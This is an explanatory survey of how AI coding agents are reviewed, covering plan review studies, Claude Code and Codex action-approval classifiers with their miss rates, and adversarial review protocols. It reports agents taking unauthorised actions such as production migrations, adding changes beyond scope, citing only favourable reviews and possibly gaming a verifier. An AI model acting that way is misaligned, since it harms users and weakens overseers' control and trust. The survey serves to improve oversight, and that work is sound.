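In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked on six simulated everyday tasks with an assistant based on GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct the actions, do both or do neither. The table shows how often the result was correct, both on average and for three of the tasks.

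| What people checked | All six tasks | Currency exchange: flawed plan | Alarm: sound plan | Trip to Japan: sound plan, frequent error in execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Actions only | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Plan only | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Plan and actions | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

The averages don't differ significantly, but individual tasks show where each kind of check can help. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the assistant carried out only one of them. Only people who could edit the plan ever got this task right. In the travel task, the plan was fine, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so people had to catch the error during execution.

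Editing also made good plans worse. On the alarm task, average plan quality fell from 5 out of 5 to 4.3 when people checked only the plan. The gain formula predicts this pattern when there are few errors to repair. A reviewer that can't edit may also cause this harm, because its questions can lead an author agent to change a sound plan.

In a study by He and colleagues, participants were poor at telling which plans were flawed when asked whether they trusted each one to lead to a correct outcome. According to the published figures, participants who couldn't edit the plans distrusted about 13% of both the flawed and the sound ones, so Youden's J was roughly zero. The study used only six plans. One of the flawed plans still led to a correct result 78% of the time without any help, so some of that trust was reasonable. Even so, flawed plans that look plausible are a problem for any reviewer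 who only reads them.

For reviewing agents, the most detailed figures come from Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*. GPA stands for Goal-Plan-Action. The framework divides the evaluation of an agent among specialised judges, each a language model with instructions for one kind of failure. Two of them deal with plans:

- **Plan Quality** is about whether the plan is a good way to reach the goal. The judge checks that the plan breaks the goal into the fewest workable steps, picks suitable tools and has the right amount of detail. If the agent replanned, the judge also checks that the new plan deals with whatever prompted the change.
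- **Plan Adherence** is about whether the agent's actions followed its plan, good or bad.

A single score for a plan's quality and the agent's adherence to it would hide whether the agent followed a bad plan perfectly or abandoned a good one. The original migration plan would score low on quality even if the author agent carried out every step.

Jia and colleagues tested the judges on execution records from an agent that answers research questions by searching the web. People had already marked the errors in these records. The judges, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, found 267 of the 281 errors in the test set (95%) and gave the correct location for 241 (86%). A single general-purpose judge found at most 154 (55%). Several judges presumably also do more work than one, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from specialisation.

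The 95% is for all the judges together, and the Plan Quality judge did much worse:

| | Plan Quality | Plan Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of this kind in the test set | 14 | 65 |
| Of these, errors with a high impact | 3 | 52 |
| Share of errors found | 71% | 89% |
| Precision (share of flagged errors that people had also marked) | 37% | 52% |
| Agreement with a person's score on a three-point scale | 69.5% | 86.4% |
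| Agreement between repeated runs (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.63 | 0.83 |

With only 14 errors, the true detection rate for Plan Quality could be anywhere from about 45% to 88%. The measured rate also fell from 71% to 52% when a stricter automatic grader replaced the human one in deciding whether a judge had found an error. The precision figures are probably too low, because the judges also flagged some real errors that nobody had marked.

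These judges read records of finished runs, so the Plan Quality judge could see how each plan had turned out. A reviewer that reads a plan before it is carried out can't see the outcome and would probably find fewer errors. The framework also has no results on plans for coding agents. Jia and colleagues tested other judges on a coding agent's records, but that agent didn't write out its plans.

### Comparing the approved plan with the execution record

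Most of the high-impact errors in the table arose because the agent did not do what it had planned. Approving a plan does not prevent this. As file contents and error messages accumulate, the plan becomes a smaller part of the model's context and may influence its actions less.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 execution records from four models repairing bugs in one harness. The instructions usually contained a four-step plan, which was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, edit the code and validate the repair. Three of the four models often skipped the second step. To measure how closely a run followed the plan, Liu and colleagues calculated three shares:

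- **Coverage:** the share of planned steps that occurred at all.
- **Order:** the largest number of planned steps that first occurred in the right order, divided by the number of planned steps.
- **Fidelity:** the number of planned steps divided by the number of planned steps plus any other kinds of step that occurred.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of coverage, order and fidelity. Suppose the approved migration plan has five steps: make a backup, rerun the duplicate query, add the rule, release the new login page and check that customers can log in. If the author agent skips the backup, coverage and order are both 4/5, fidelity is 1, and the score is 0.86. If it completes all five steps in order but also tidies an index, fidelity is 5/6, and the score is 0.94. The two scores are close, although the first run could have lost the shop's data and the second did no harm.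 A score like this is useful for studying thousands of runs, but a reviewer of one migration needs the list of deviations.

A deviation from the plan isn't always a mistake. Two of the models often ran the project's existing tests, which wasn't in the plan but helps validate a repair. *From Plan to Action* reports that two models followed the plan significantly more closely in successful runs, while the other two showed no clear relation between following the plan and success. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) also found deviations in successful runs. The plan itself was sometimes the obstacle. Models repaired a few bugs only when they had no plan. When they followed one, they wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then repeatedly edited the code to satisfy it.

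A reviewer should therefore ask for an explanation of each deviation. In the migration, skipping the backup or changing a table outside the plan is serious enough to need a new approval, but reading an extra file is not.

The study also gives some support for reviewing plans for missing steps. Success rates fell when Liu and colleagues removed one step from the plan, and they conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan. Part of the effect had little to do with planning, because one model, DeepSeek-R1, often began to write malformed tool requests when its instructions changed. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success rates for all four models. However, the harness supplied the plan, which was a general routine, so the study doesn't show how agents treat a plan they wrote themselves and a reviewer approved.

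### Reviewers that approve single actions

Comparison with the execution record can show that an agent skipped a backup, but too late to prevent any resulting damage. To prevent it, a reviewer must examine risky actions before the harness carries them out. Claude Code and Codex both have a reviewer that does this, separate from the agent that does the work.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that replaces most requests for a user's permission. It reviews actions such as shell commands and requests to outside services, but not file reads or edits to files inside the project. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the exact commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. Anthropic wanted it to judge actions without the agent's justification, and in tests it performed worse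 when it also saw the explanations and results. When it saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The review has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic tested both on three sets of actions:

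| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Unauthorised actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 52 unauthorised actions came from sessions in which Claude went beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The set also leaves out actions that nobody ever noticed.

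In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who wrote "Clean up the PR" (pull request) had not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

False alarms do much less harm here than in a review of finished code. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. But a mistaken block doesn't change any correct work, and the agent receives the reason for it and usually finds another way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and escalates to the user.

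Anthropic's log of past incidents includes attempts to run migrations on a production database, the one that customers use. In the example, the classifier should block the deletion of the user names, because nobody asked for it. It would probably allow the new rule against duplicate addresses, because the task calls for that rule and the classifier has no access to the results of any query that would show it to be impossible. This kind of reviewer can't replace plan review, because it checks whether an action is authorised and how much harm it could do, but not whether the plan will work.

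*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's system for reviewing actions by Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, and a second agent, running on GPT-5.4, reviews only its requests to act outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the system changes only who reviews these requests, not the limits of the sandbox. In an illustrative example from OpenAI's own use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review, and the reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

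In tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved and denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues don't give sample sizes for either figure. The 0.9% of real requests it denied aren't necessarily false alarms, because users approve many requests without reading them. The reviewer also never sees what Codex does inside the sandbox. If the sandbox contained the only copy of a database, Codex could delete the user names in it without review.

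The companies' miss rates aren't comparable because each company used its own cases. A test by outsiders gave a far worse result for Claude Code. Its auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that it should have stopped, according to *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary on besthub.dev. The scenarios were built to vary the risk and the number of objects affected.

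Having people approve every action doesn't necessarily stop more dangerous commands than using a classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received a permission request for a clearly dangerous command at some point in their session. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they worked in a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result.

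The same announcement reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to approve single actions. Users may read plans more carefully, or they may have more preferences about a plan than about a command. For high-stakes changes to production systems, such as this migration, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

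## How findings are disputed and turned into changes

A review of finished work usually produces some wrong findings. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) had eight models review real code changes. Depending on the model, between 19% and 42% of the comments described code that the model had not seen or made false claims about it. People eventually stop reading such reports. The curl project, which maintains a widely used download program, ended its rewards for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%, according to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026). An author agent is more likely to act on a mistaken finding and break correct code. Someone therefore has to decide which findings to accept before the code is changed.

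### Who decides

In UT Austin's procedure, the author agent answers each finding and may object, so the agent whose work is under review makes the first decision. A person then settles whatever remains open.

*MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate agent, the "meta-reviewer", to decide how to act on reviews. In its Multi-Agent Review System, several reviewers each accept or reject the author agent's answer, state their confidence and give reasons, without seeing each other's reviews. The meta-reviewer weighs the reviews and either accepts the answer or sends the author agent a single set of suggestions, so that it doesn't receive overlapping or contradictory comments. The process repeats until the meta-reviewer accepts the answer or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

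Wang and colleagues tested MARS on exam questions and school mathematics with older models such as GPT-3.5. It was about as accurate as a debate among the agents and used about half as many tokens. They name over-correction as a limitation, because a mistaken rejection can lead the author agent away from a correct answer. They prompt the author agent to keep its answer if it disagrees with the meta-reviewer, but can't guarantee that it will.

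Giving reviewers different personalities, such as "conservative" or "aggressive", mostly made the results worse. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4 percentage points for all five models on two of the three question sets, and results on the third were mixed. The aggressive reviewers often raised needless objections to correct answers. An adversarial reviewer should therefore be told to look for a failing case, which is a more specific task than being harsh.

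### The Adversarial Review protocol

Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, replace the panel with two agents that argue about the review. Their protocol, AR for short, works as follows:

1. The author agent produces a version of the code or plan, which then stays frozen.
2. A reviewer reads it and writes a review.
3. A critic in a fresh context reads the same material and the review. It looks for findings that aren't real bugs and for bugs that the reviewer missed.
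4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer responds with a revised review, and the critic judges that one. They can repeat this for up to five rounds.
5. The author agent edits the work to address the agreed review, and the process starts again on the new version.
6. The loop ends when the reviewer finds nothing on its first reading and the critic agrees at once.

Freezing the work keeps the author agent from acting on a finding that the critic is about to refute.

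Qiu and Gill tested AR on 105 programming-contest tasks from LiveCodeBench, 57 of them hard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every role.

| Method | Agents | All tasks solved | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 61% |
| Self-critique | 1 | 77% | 61% |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 63% |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 60% |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 68% |
| AR | 3 | 87% | 75% |

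(The paper's text also gives MARS 85%, but it puts AR five points ahead, which fits only the 82% in its table.)

AR solved about ten more tasks than the author agent did without review, and about five more than MARS. The lead over MARS could be due to chance, because five extra tasks would give a p-value of about 0.06 even if AR solved every task that MARS did.

The comparison also varies the number of revisions along with the review method. The author agent revised its program once with one or two reviewers, up to twice with MARS, and until the review came back clean with AR. Some of AR's gain may therefore come from the extra rounds, which also helped in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, rather than from the critic. Giving a single reviewer as many rounds as AR would separate the two effects. The reviewer and critic also argued without test results, although a quick test could have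 settled some of their disputes.

On the 500 repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the author agent solved 71.6% without review, 72.6% with MARS and 75.2% with AR. With AR, it solved 18 more tasks than without review and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Here, too, the critic was not the only difference, because only AR required the agent to write a plan with the root cause and the alternatives it had rejected, and to have that plan reviewed before it edited any code.

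No script enforced the protocol on these tasks. The author agent read the rules in a text file, launched the reviewer and the critic itself, and decided when to edit. This makes AR easy to adopt, but the freeze is only an instruction, and the author agent controls its own review.

### False consensus

A critic is useful only if it disagrees when it should. To see whether it did, Qiu and Gill scored the reviews themselves on 100 code changes from SWE-PRBench. Kumar built this benchmark from 350 pull requests in 65 open-source projects, together with the comments that human reviewers had written on them. A language model acts as the judge and sorts each of the agent's comments into one of three groups:

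- **Confirmed:** a human reviewer raised the same problem.
- **Plausible:** the comment is correct, but no human reviewer made it.
- **Fabricated:** the comment refers to code that the agent was not shown, or it is false.

The score is F1, which Song also used to combine precision with the detection rate. If the human reviewers raised four problems and the agent writes five comments, two of which match, its precision is 40%, its detection rate is 50%, and its F1 is 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 + 0.5) = 0.44. A correct comment that no human made lowers precision, so the score measures similarity to a human review more than correctness. The judge's labels agreed well but not perfectly with a separate application of the same rules (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and Kumar checked only 30 comments.

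| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| AR, original version | 0.457 |
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| MARS | 0.501 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.503 |
| AR, repaired version | 0.533 |

The original version of AR, which had done best on the contest tasks, came last. Adding a critic to a single reviewer made the reviews worse. Qiu and Gill attribute this to what they call false consensus, in which the agents agree without enough evidence, and they describe two cases.

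In the first, the reviewer reported one real bug and two or three vague concerns. The critic accepted all of them and added a speculative bug of its own. Each became a separate comment, and the judge marked three of the five as fabricated. The F1 for this change was 0.250.

In the second case, the reviewer approved a change that contained a bug. The critic raised a valid objection, which Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer responded with a confident argument about the file as a whole but cited no code. The critic gave in, and the final review omitted the bug. AR scored 0.286 on this change, while MARS reported the bug and scored 0.667.

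Someone who reads only the final review would think two agents had checked the work and agreed. In the second case, the author agent never learns of the objection, so it can't correct the mistake. The harness should therefore save the whole exchange and pass along objections the critic has withdrawn, at least when nobody cited code or ran a test to refute them.

### A duty to cite code

The original critic could only agree or disagree. Qiu and Gill fixed the protocol by giving the critic three verdicts and telling the reviewer how to respond to each. The examples here are invented and use the shop's price cache, where customer "a" with item "bc" and customer "ab" with item "c" share the key "abc".

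| Critic's verdict | What the reviewer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Keep every finding unchanged | The critic confirms that both pairs produce "abc" |
| Disagree, citing code that contradicts a finding | Revise or drop the finding | The critic cites a line that pads all customer names to the same length |
| Disagree, with a doubt but no code to cite | Cite code that confirms the finding and keep it, or cite code that refutes it and drop it | The critic suspects that all names have the same length, and the reviewer cites the form that accepts 1 to 30 letters |

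With these rules, AR's F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533. Half of this increase only made up AR's earlier shortfall against a single reviewer. AR finished 0.038 above a single reviewer and 0.030 above two independent ones, but the paper gives no margins of error.

Qiu and Gill also scored the repaired prompts on the same 100 changes where they had found the two failures. They reported no result on separate data, though the benchmark has 250 more changes they could have used. They revised the prompts only once, so the score is probably not greatly inflated, but the small lead over the other methods could disappear on new changes. The SWE-bench Verified result comes from the version with two verdicts, so it isn't known whether the repair leads to better code.

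The new rules still leave two gaps. The critic can agree without citing anything, so it can still confirm weak findings. The reviewer must also include any missed bug that the critic names, even if the critic gives no evidence. A team that copies the protocol should make both agents support every finding with a requirement and a specific line or input.

Citing code doesn't settle every dispute, because both agents may misread the same line. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that would have let attackers decrypt messages by watching how the program handled malformed ones. More than 80 agents endorsed the finding, including some whose only role was to attack it. A single test then showed that the flaw didn't exist. When a test is possible, its result should outweigh a cited line, and a cited line should outweigh agreement among any number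 of agents.

An agent also needs good access to code to cite it. Kumar found that all eight models reviewed worse when the prompt contained extra material about the surrounding code. On problems that depended on such code, Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall score fell from 0.22 to 0.10. But at OpenAI, a reviewer with access to the whole project did better. The results may differ because Kumar's models received a fixed selection of text, while OpenAI's reviewer could open the files it needed and run code. If so, the critic should be able to search the project for itself.

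### Two revisions with opposite outcomes

Once the findings are upheld, the author agent has to change its work to address them. Qiu and Gill describe one SWE-bench Verified task where the dispute led to a better repair and another where it led to a worse one.

The first concerns matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. When several charts share an axis, a program can hide the labels on the inner ones, but clearing a chart erased this setting and the labels came back. Without review, the author agent added code that restored the setting after it was erased. With MARS, it did much the same. The patches were 45 and 50 lines long, and both failed the hidden tests.

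Under AR, the reviewer at first made the same mistake, but the critic noticed it immediately and the two agreed on the real cause. The author agent then changed the function that erased the setting, and its patch of about 20 lines passed.

In the second task, the author agent had to add an option for extra header rows when astropy, a library for astronomers, writes tables in a certain text format. Without review, its 24-line patch passed the hidden tests. Under AR, the reviewer asked during plan review what would happen if a user called `read()` separately, and the critic did not reject the question as outside the task. The author agent then removed a fixed setting and added a new `read()` method, and its 32-line patch failed.

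Qiu and Gill treat the extra changes as scope creep, meaning work that goes beyond what was asked. The example is slightly debatable, since someone who writes a table with extra header rows may well want to read it back. The paper doesn't identify which change made the tests fail, so the reviewer may have raised a reasonable question that the author agent then handled badly. Either way, the author agent made an edit in response to a question without anyone deciding that the task required it.

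The author agent already had instructions to fix exactly the issue described and add no features, so instructions alone did not prevent this. AR's reviewer had a very broad assignment that covered correctness, architecture and best practices but did not mention scope. The MARS reviewers had explicit instructions to check for unrelated additions.

AR also doesn't let the author agent refuse a finding. Once the reviewer and critic agree, the author has to address everything they list. UT Austin's procedure and the original MARS both let the author object, which seems safer, provided the author supports its objection with evidence too.

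### Keeping revisions within the task

Agents add unrequested changes even when no reviewer encourages them to. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* measures this on successful patches by 18 models by undoing each block of changed lines separately and rerunning the task's tests. A block counts as unneeded if the tests still pass. On SWE-bench Verified, 11% of the code blocks in an average patch were unneeded, and 89% of those the study could examine changed how the program behaved, for example by raising an error on inputs the task didn't mention.

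Agents are no worse than people by this measure, since about 14% of the blocks in the developers' own fixes were unnecessary. The developers did better on a stricter check that also compared the program's behaviour.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) gives a much higher figure. Two language models identified scope creep in 50–65% of successful patches that were longer than the human fix. The two results are compatible because the study examined only these longer patches and counted a patch if any part of it went too far. Its figure also relies on the models' classifications, while the 11% comes from rerunning tests.

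In the first study, the share of unneeded code was only slightly larger in what agents wrote while revising a fix (29%) than in their first attempt (25%). These shares pool all blocks, so patches with many unneeded blocks count more here than in the 11% figure. The agents made these revisions on their own, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a reviewer asks speculative questions.

It is better to keep unneeded code out of a change than to remove it afterwards, which is difficult. When asked to audit their own changes, agents found 36% of the unneeded code, and about a third of what they picked out was needed. Automatic removal, guided by the tests the agent could see, removed 67%, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11% of the trimmed patches no longer solved the task.

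A reviewer can help by sorting its findings before the author agent edits anything:

| Finding about the price cache | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Two customers share a price, which the task forbids | The author agent repairs it |
| The new key breaks a report that worked before | The author agent repairs it, because the change caused the fault |
| Prices never expire, and the task doesn't mention expiry | A person decides whether this belongs to the task |
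| The class could have a clearer name | The team records it for later, or drops it |

After the revision, the reviewer can match each changed block to a requirement or an accepted finding. The author agent then has to explain or undo any change that matches neither. This takes longer than reading the author agent's summary, but a team that saves a copy of the work before each revision only has to check the latest differences.

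### When the loop stops

Author agents are poor at ending a loop of revisions. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 60 Java programs with little left to improve. A simulated user asked ten times in a row for further refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and never named anything specific to change.

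Most of the improvement in measured code quality came in the first turn. Later turns mostly added code and made its parts more dependent on one another. The models left the code unchanged in only 454 of the 3,000 turns, and they resumed editing even after declaring the work complete. In the most extreme result, the edits before the first stop added up to 31 times the size of the original program. In a smaller test with GPT-5.5, more reasoning effort led the model to add and later remove more code.

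Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who is never satisfied, so these figures don't describe ordinary sessions. But a reviewer that raises a new minor point in every round puts the author agent in much the same position, so the harness or a person has to set the rule for stopping.

Continuing to revise a program after it works can break it. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters revised their programs three times. When every program had to go through every round, each round broke more programs than it fixed. In one arrangement, the net losses were 6, 7 and 22 problems. When the harness left working programs alone, the number of solved problems rose with each round. Larger models break correct code less often, but leaving working programs alone protects their code too.

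AR's stopping rule can require changes even when no findings are open. Suppose the reviewer reports a bug that doesn't exist, and the critic refutes it with a line of code. The agreed review is now empty, but because the agents needed a second round to agree, the protocol still requires a new version of the work, so the author agent has to edit code in which nobody has found a fault. A better rule would consider only which findings are still open.

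A limit on review rounds can leave the final changes unreviewed. In the version of MARS that Qiu and Gill used on SWE-bench Verified, the author agent stops right after its second revision, so no reviewer sees the final code. UT Austin's rule that reaching the limit doesn't count as approval guards against accepting such code.

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a survey of fifty agent loops, recommends measuring every round against the same fixed standard and stopping when progress stalls or the budget runs out, rather than after an arbitrary number of rounds. *AstroReview* (2025) describes a loop that improves proposals for telescope time. The loop runs for at most three rounds and stops earlier only if the text has barely changed and the score has risen by less than one point, because either sign of stalled progress alone could occur by chance.

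These sources describe practice and offer little experimental evidence for any particular threshold. Together with the failures above, they suggest these rules for the price cache or a similar change:

1. Before the first round, the team fixes the requirements and the tests that decide acceptance.
2. The author agent makes one repair at a time and reruns all the tests after each. If an earlier test now fails, it undoes the repair.
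3. The team accepts a version when its tests pass, no blocker is open, and a reviewer has seen that exact version.
4. If two rounds in a row close no finding, or the budget runs out, the loop stops without approval and a person receives the open findings.
5. The team keeps the best version so far, which may not be the latest.

The last rule also appears in *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), where researchers repeatedly revised the instructions for a model that labels classroom conversations. Some revisions made the labels worse, so the paper recommends choosing among the versions based on data not used in the revisions.

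### When the author agent can ask again

Each round also gives the author agent another chance at a favourable verdict. Suppose a reviewer has a 60% chance of detecting a given wrong output on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one approval is 40% if the author agent submits that output once, 64% if it submits it twice and 78% if it submits it three times. Real verdicts on the same work are correlated, so the chance would rise more slowly. Still, a later approval should never cancel an earlier finding. A finding should close only when a test or cited code refutes it, or when the author agent has repaired the fault.

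An author agent that gets detailed answers can also learn what the reviewer accepts. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested a related situation in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, with an automatic checker in place of a reviewing agent. Their agent designed programs that learn from data to make predictions, such as whether a loan applicant is a good risk, and explained its choices in a list of claims. If the agent claimed that an applicant's age was important, the checker removed age from the data, retrained the program and passed the claim if accuracy fell.

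In one arrangement, the agent had to submit its design and claims without consulting the checker. In the other, it could first query the checker up to four times per attempt to test the effect of removing particular pieces of data, and it used nearly all of these queries. Lee and colleagues then measured how faithful the claims were on held-out data, which had not influenced the agent's choices. The score is roughly the average loss of accuracy when the checker contradicts a claim, so a higher score means the stated reasons mattered more.

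| Task | Claims that passed, without and with queries | Held-out score, without and with queries |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 40% → 50% | 0.034 → 0.016 |
| Madelon (artificial data) | 50% → 51% | 0.188 → 0.095 |
| Product descriptions | 54% → 49% | 0.069 → 0.024 |
| Breast cancer recurrence | 38% → 41% | 0.008 → 0.009 |
| Butterfly species | 49% → 50% | 0.093 → 0.090 |
| Electricity prices | 46% → 49% | 0.040 → 0.041 |

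On credit risk, the claims scored better with the checker but were less than half as faithful on new data, probably because the agent had kept claims that passed partly by luck. On Madelon, the agent also stated only about 15 claims per attempt instead of 26. The held-out score fell clearly on three tasks and barely changed on the other three.

This is weak evidence. Lee and colleagues used one model and ran each arrangement three times per task. Only the fall on credit risk was larger than the uncertainty between runs. Even that fall may be partly due to the scoring method, which limits the score of designs that use ten or fewer pieces of data. All the winning credit designs with queries used ten or fewer, while all those without queries used more.

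A second experiment made the checker's score part of what the agent was trying to maximise. The agent could have raised its average by leaving out weak claims, but it didn't, even when the score was heavily weighted. When Lee and colleagues explained the scoring rule and told it to state fewer claims, it did so on four of the six tasks. The ordinary feedback didn't include the number of claims, so the agent had little chance to discover this strategy. An author agent that reads a reviewer's full reasoning has much more information it could use to find one.

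An author agent can still consult a reviewer before it finishes. Early questions can prevent mistakes, and a failing test is useful because the author agent can run it again. But after several consultations, an approval from the same reviewer is weaker evidence than it would have been the first time. The final decision should therefore rest on something the author agent could not consult, such as withheld tests or a reviewer that took no part in the earlier rounds. The harness should also record how often the author agent asked, so that whoever accepts the work knows how many attempts came before the approval.

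## What human reviewers add

In the procedures described so far, a person settles open disputes, decides what the task includes and accepts the final version. Human review is slow and expensive, so it matters which of these jobs a second model could take over.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can displace human inspection, based partly on the rise in SWE-bench scores from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. Those scores don't show that an agent would notice a badly chosen task or a missing requirement. Each SWE-bench task comes with a written problem and tests that define success, so somebody has already decided that the bug is worth fixing and what counts as fixed.

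### What a second model often can't judge

Suppose the author agent has repaired the shop's price cache, and no reviewer can find two pairs that share a key. The shop's manager may know that prices will soon change every few minutes, which will make the cache useless. A model that has read only the task and the code doesn't have this information.

Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents*, reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that product managers used to screen requests before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. Now that code is cheap, he argues, this screening falls to the reviewer. By then the work already exists and people may be reluctant to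 throw it away, so it makes more sense for a person to confirm the task before the author agent starts.

People can also know requirements that nobody wrote down. At HireNimbus, for example, someone who sent the invoices would probably have thought of the deposits that the payment feature's contract left out. Here the model lacks information more than ability, so an AI reviewer can check the requirement too if the team writes it down. But people often notice an unwritten requirement only when they see a result that violates it.

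Reviewers have this advantage only if they know the project. A colleague from another team may have no more context than the model. In the LeadDev survey, only 18% of respondents said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system.

Third, a person can be held responsible for the result. An employer can ask an engineer to explain a decision and can fire her if she keeps making bad ones, but a model has nothing comparable at stake. LeadDev asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. 48% of respondents chose the person who requested the change, and 14% chose the person who approved it. The requester may never have seen the code, so a team should name the responsible person beforehand and give them the time and authority to stop the change.

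### Two research papers that experts rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed case of expert review. The researchers gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data given to a model that works on tables no longer resemble the data it handled before. Each agent had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with six days, $3,000 of model use, and graphics processors for its experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version.

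The agents did all the engineering, and the experts found a few minor results interesting. But the experts rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers. One was a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form, and three were outside services. The subagent's last reviews contained most of the experts' main objections:

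| Expert's objection | Subagent's final review |
|---|---|
| The five main traits looked hand-picked | Called the traits hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case" |
| The paper drew a general conclusion from a few failed experiments | Objected that six hand-designed statistics can't establish that no advantage exists |
| One measure might be circular | Asked how a fixed word list could measure wordiness and not topic |
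| The work added little to two earlier papers, which the expert named | Called the result weak and mostly a confirmation of what people already expected |
| The writing was dense and full of hedges | Criticised a 40-line block of hedging |

The experts' main contribution was to recognise which faults ruined the papers. The AI reviews mentioned the hand-picked data alongside many minor points, and the agents gave them all similar weight, mostly responding by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The reviews did prompt one agent to run stronger experiments after its first rejection, and a comparison with a rival method then overturned its main claim. But neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours.

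Both agents also gave too much weight to a favourable verdict when reviewers disagreed. One outside service recommended accepting early drafts, while the other reviewers were much more critical, and both agents cited the favourable verdict in their final reports. A person who receives several AI reviews should therefore see all of them rather than the author agent's summary.

The subagent never recommended acceptance, but this doesn't show that it can tell good research from bad. Both papers were poor, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. The experts' reviews weren't blind, since they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Two papers are also too few to show how often an AI reviewer would miss the decisive fault altogether. A repeat of one task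 with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex failed in much the same way, which makes it less likely that the failures were specific to one model or harness.

### Time, attention and fluent text

Human reviewers have long used good writing as a sign of good work. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that this no longer works for research papers because anyone can now generate competent prose, and he proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. That goes rather far, since an unclear paper is a problem for its readers, but he is right that fluency is no longer evidence of effort.

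*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a model-written review that seemed competent at first but left out eleven of the papers the researchers had assigned. A reviewer can find such a gap, however good the prose is, by comparing the review's references with the list of assigned papers. A code reviewer can likewise check the code against the list of requirements before reading the author agent's description.

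People also pay less attention when they have to approve many things, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment with permission requests. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* could hardly tell flawed plans from sound ones. Both studies involved quick decisions in artificial settings, so an engineer reading a change to her own project would probably do better.

Reading code in detail takes time that many reviewers don't have. In the LeadDev survey, 58% of respondents said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated code as thoroughly as code written by people.

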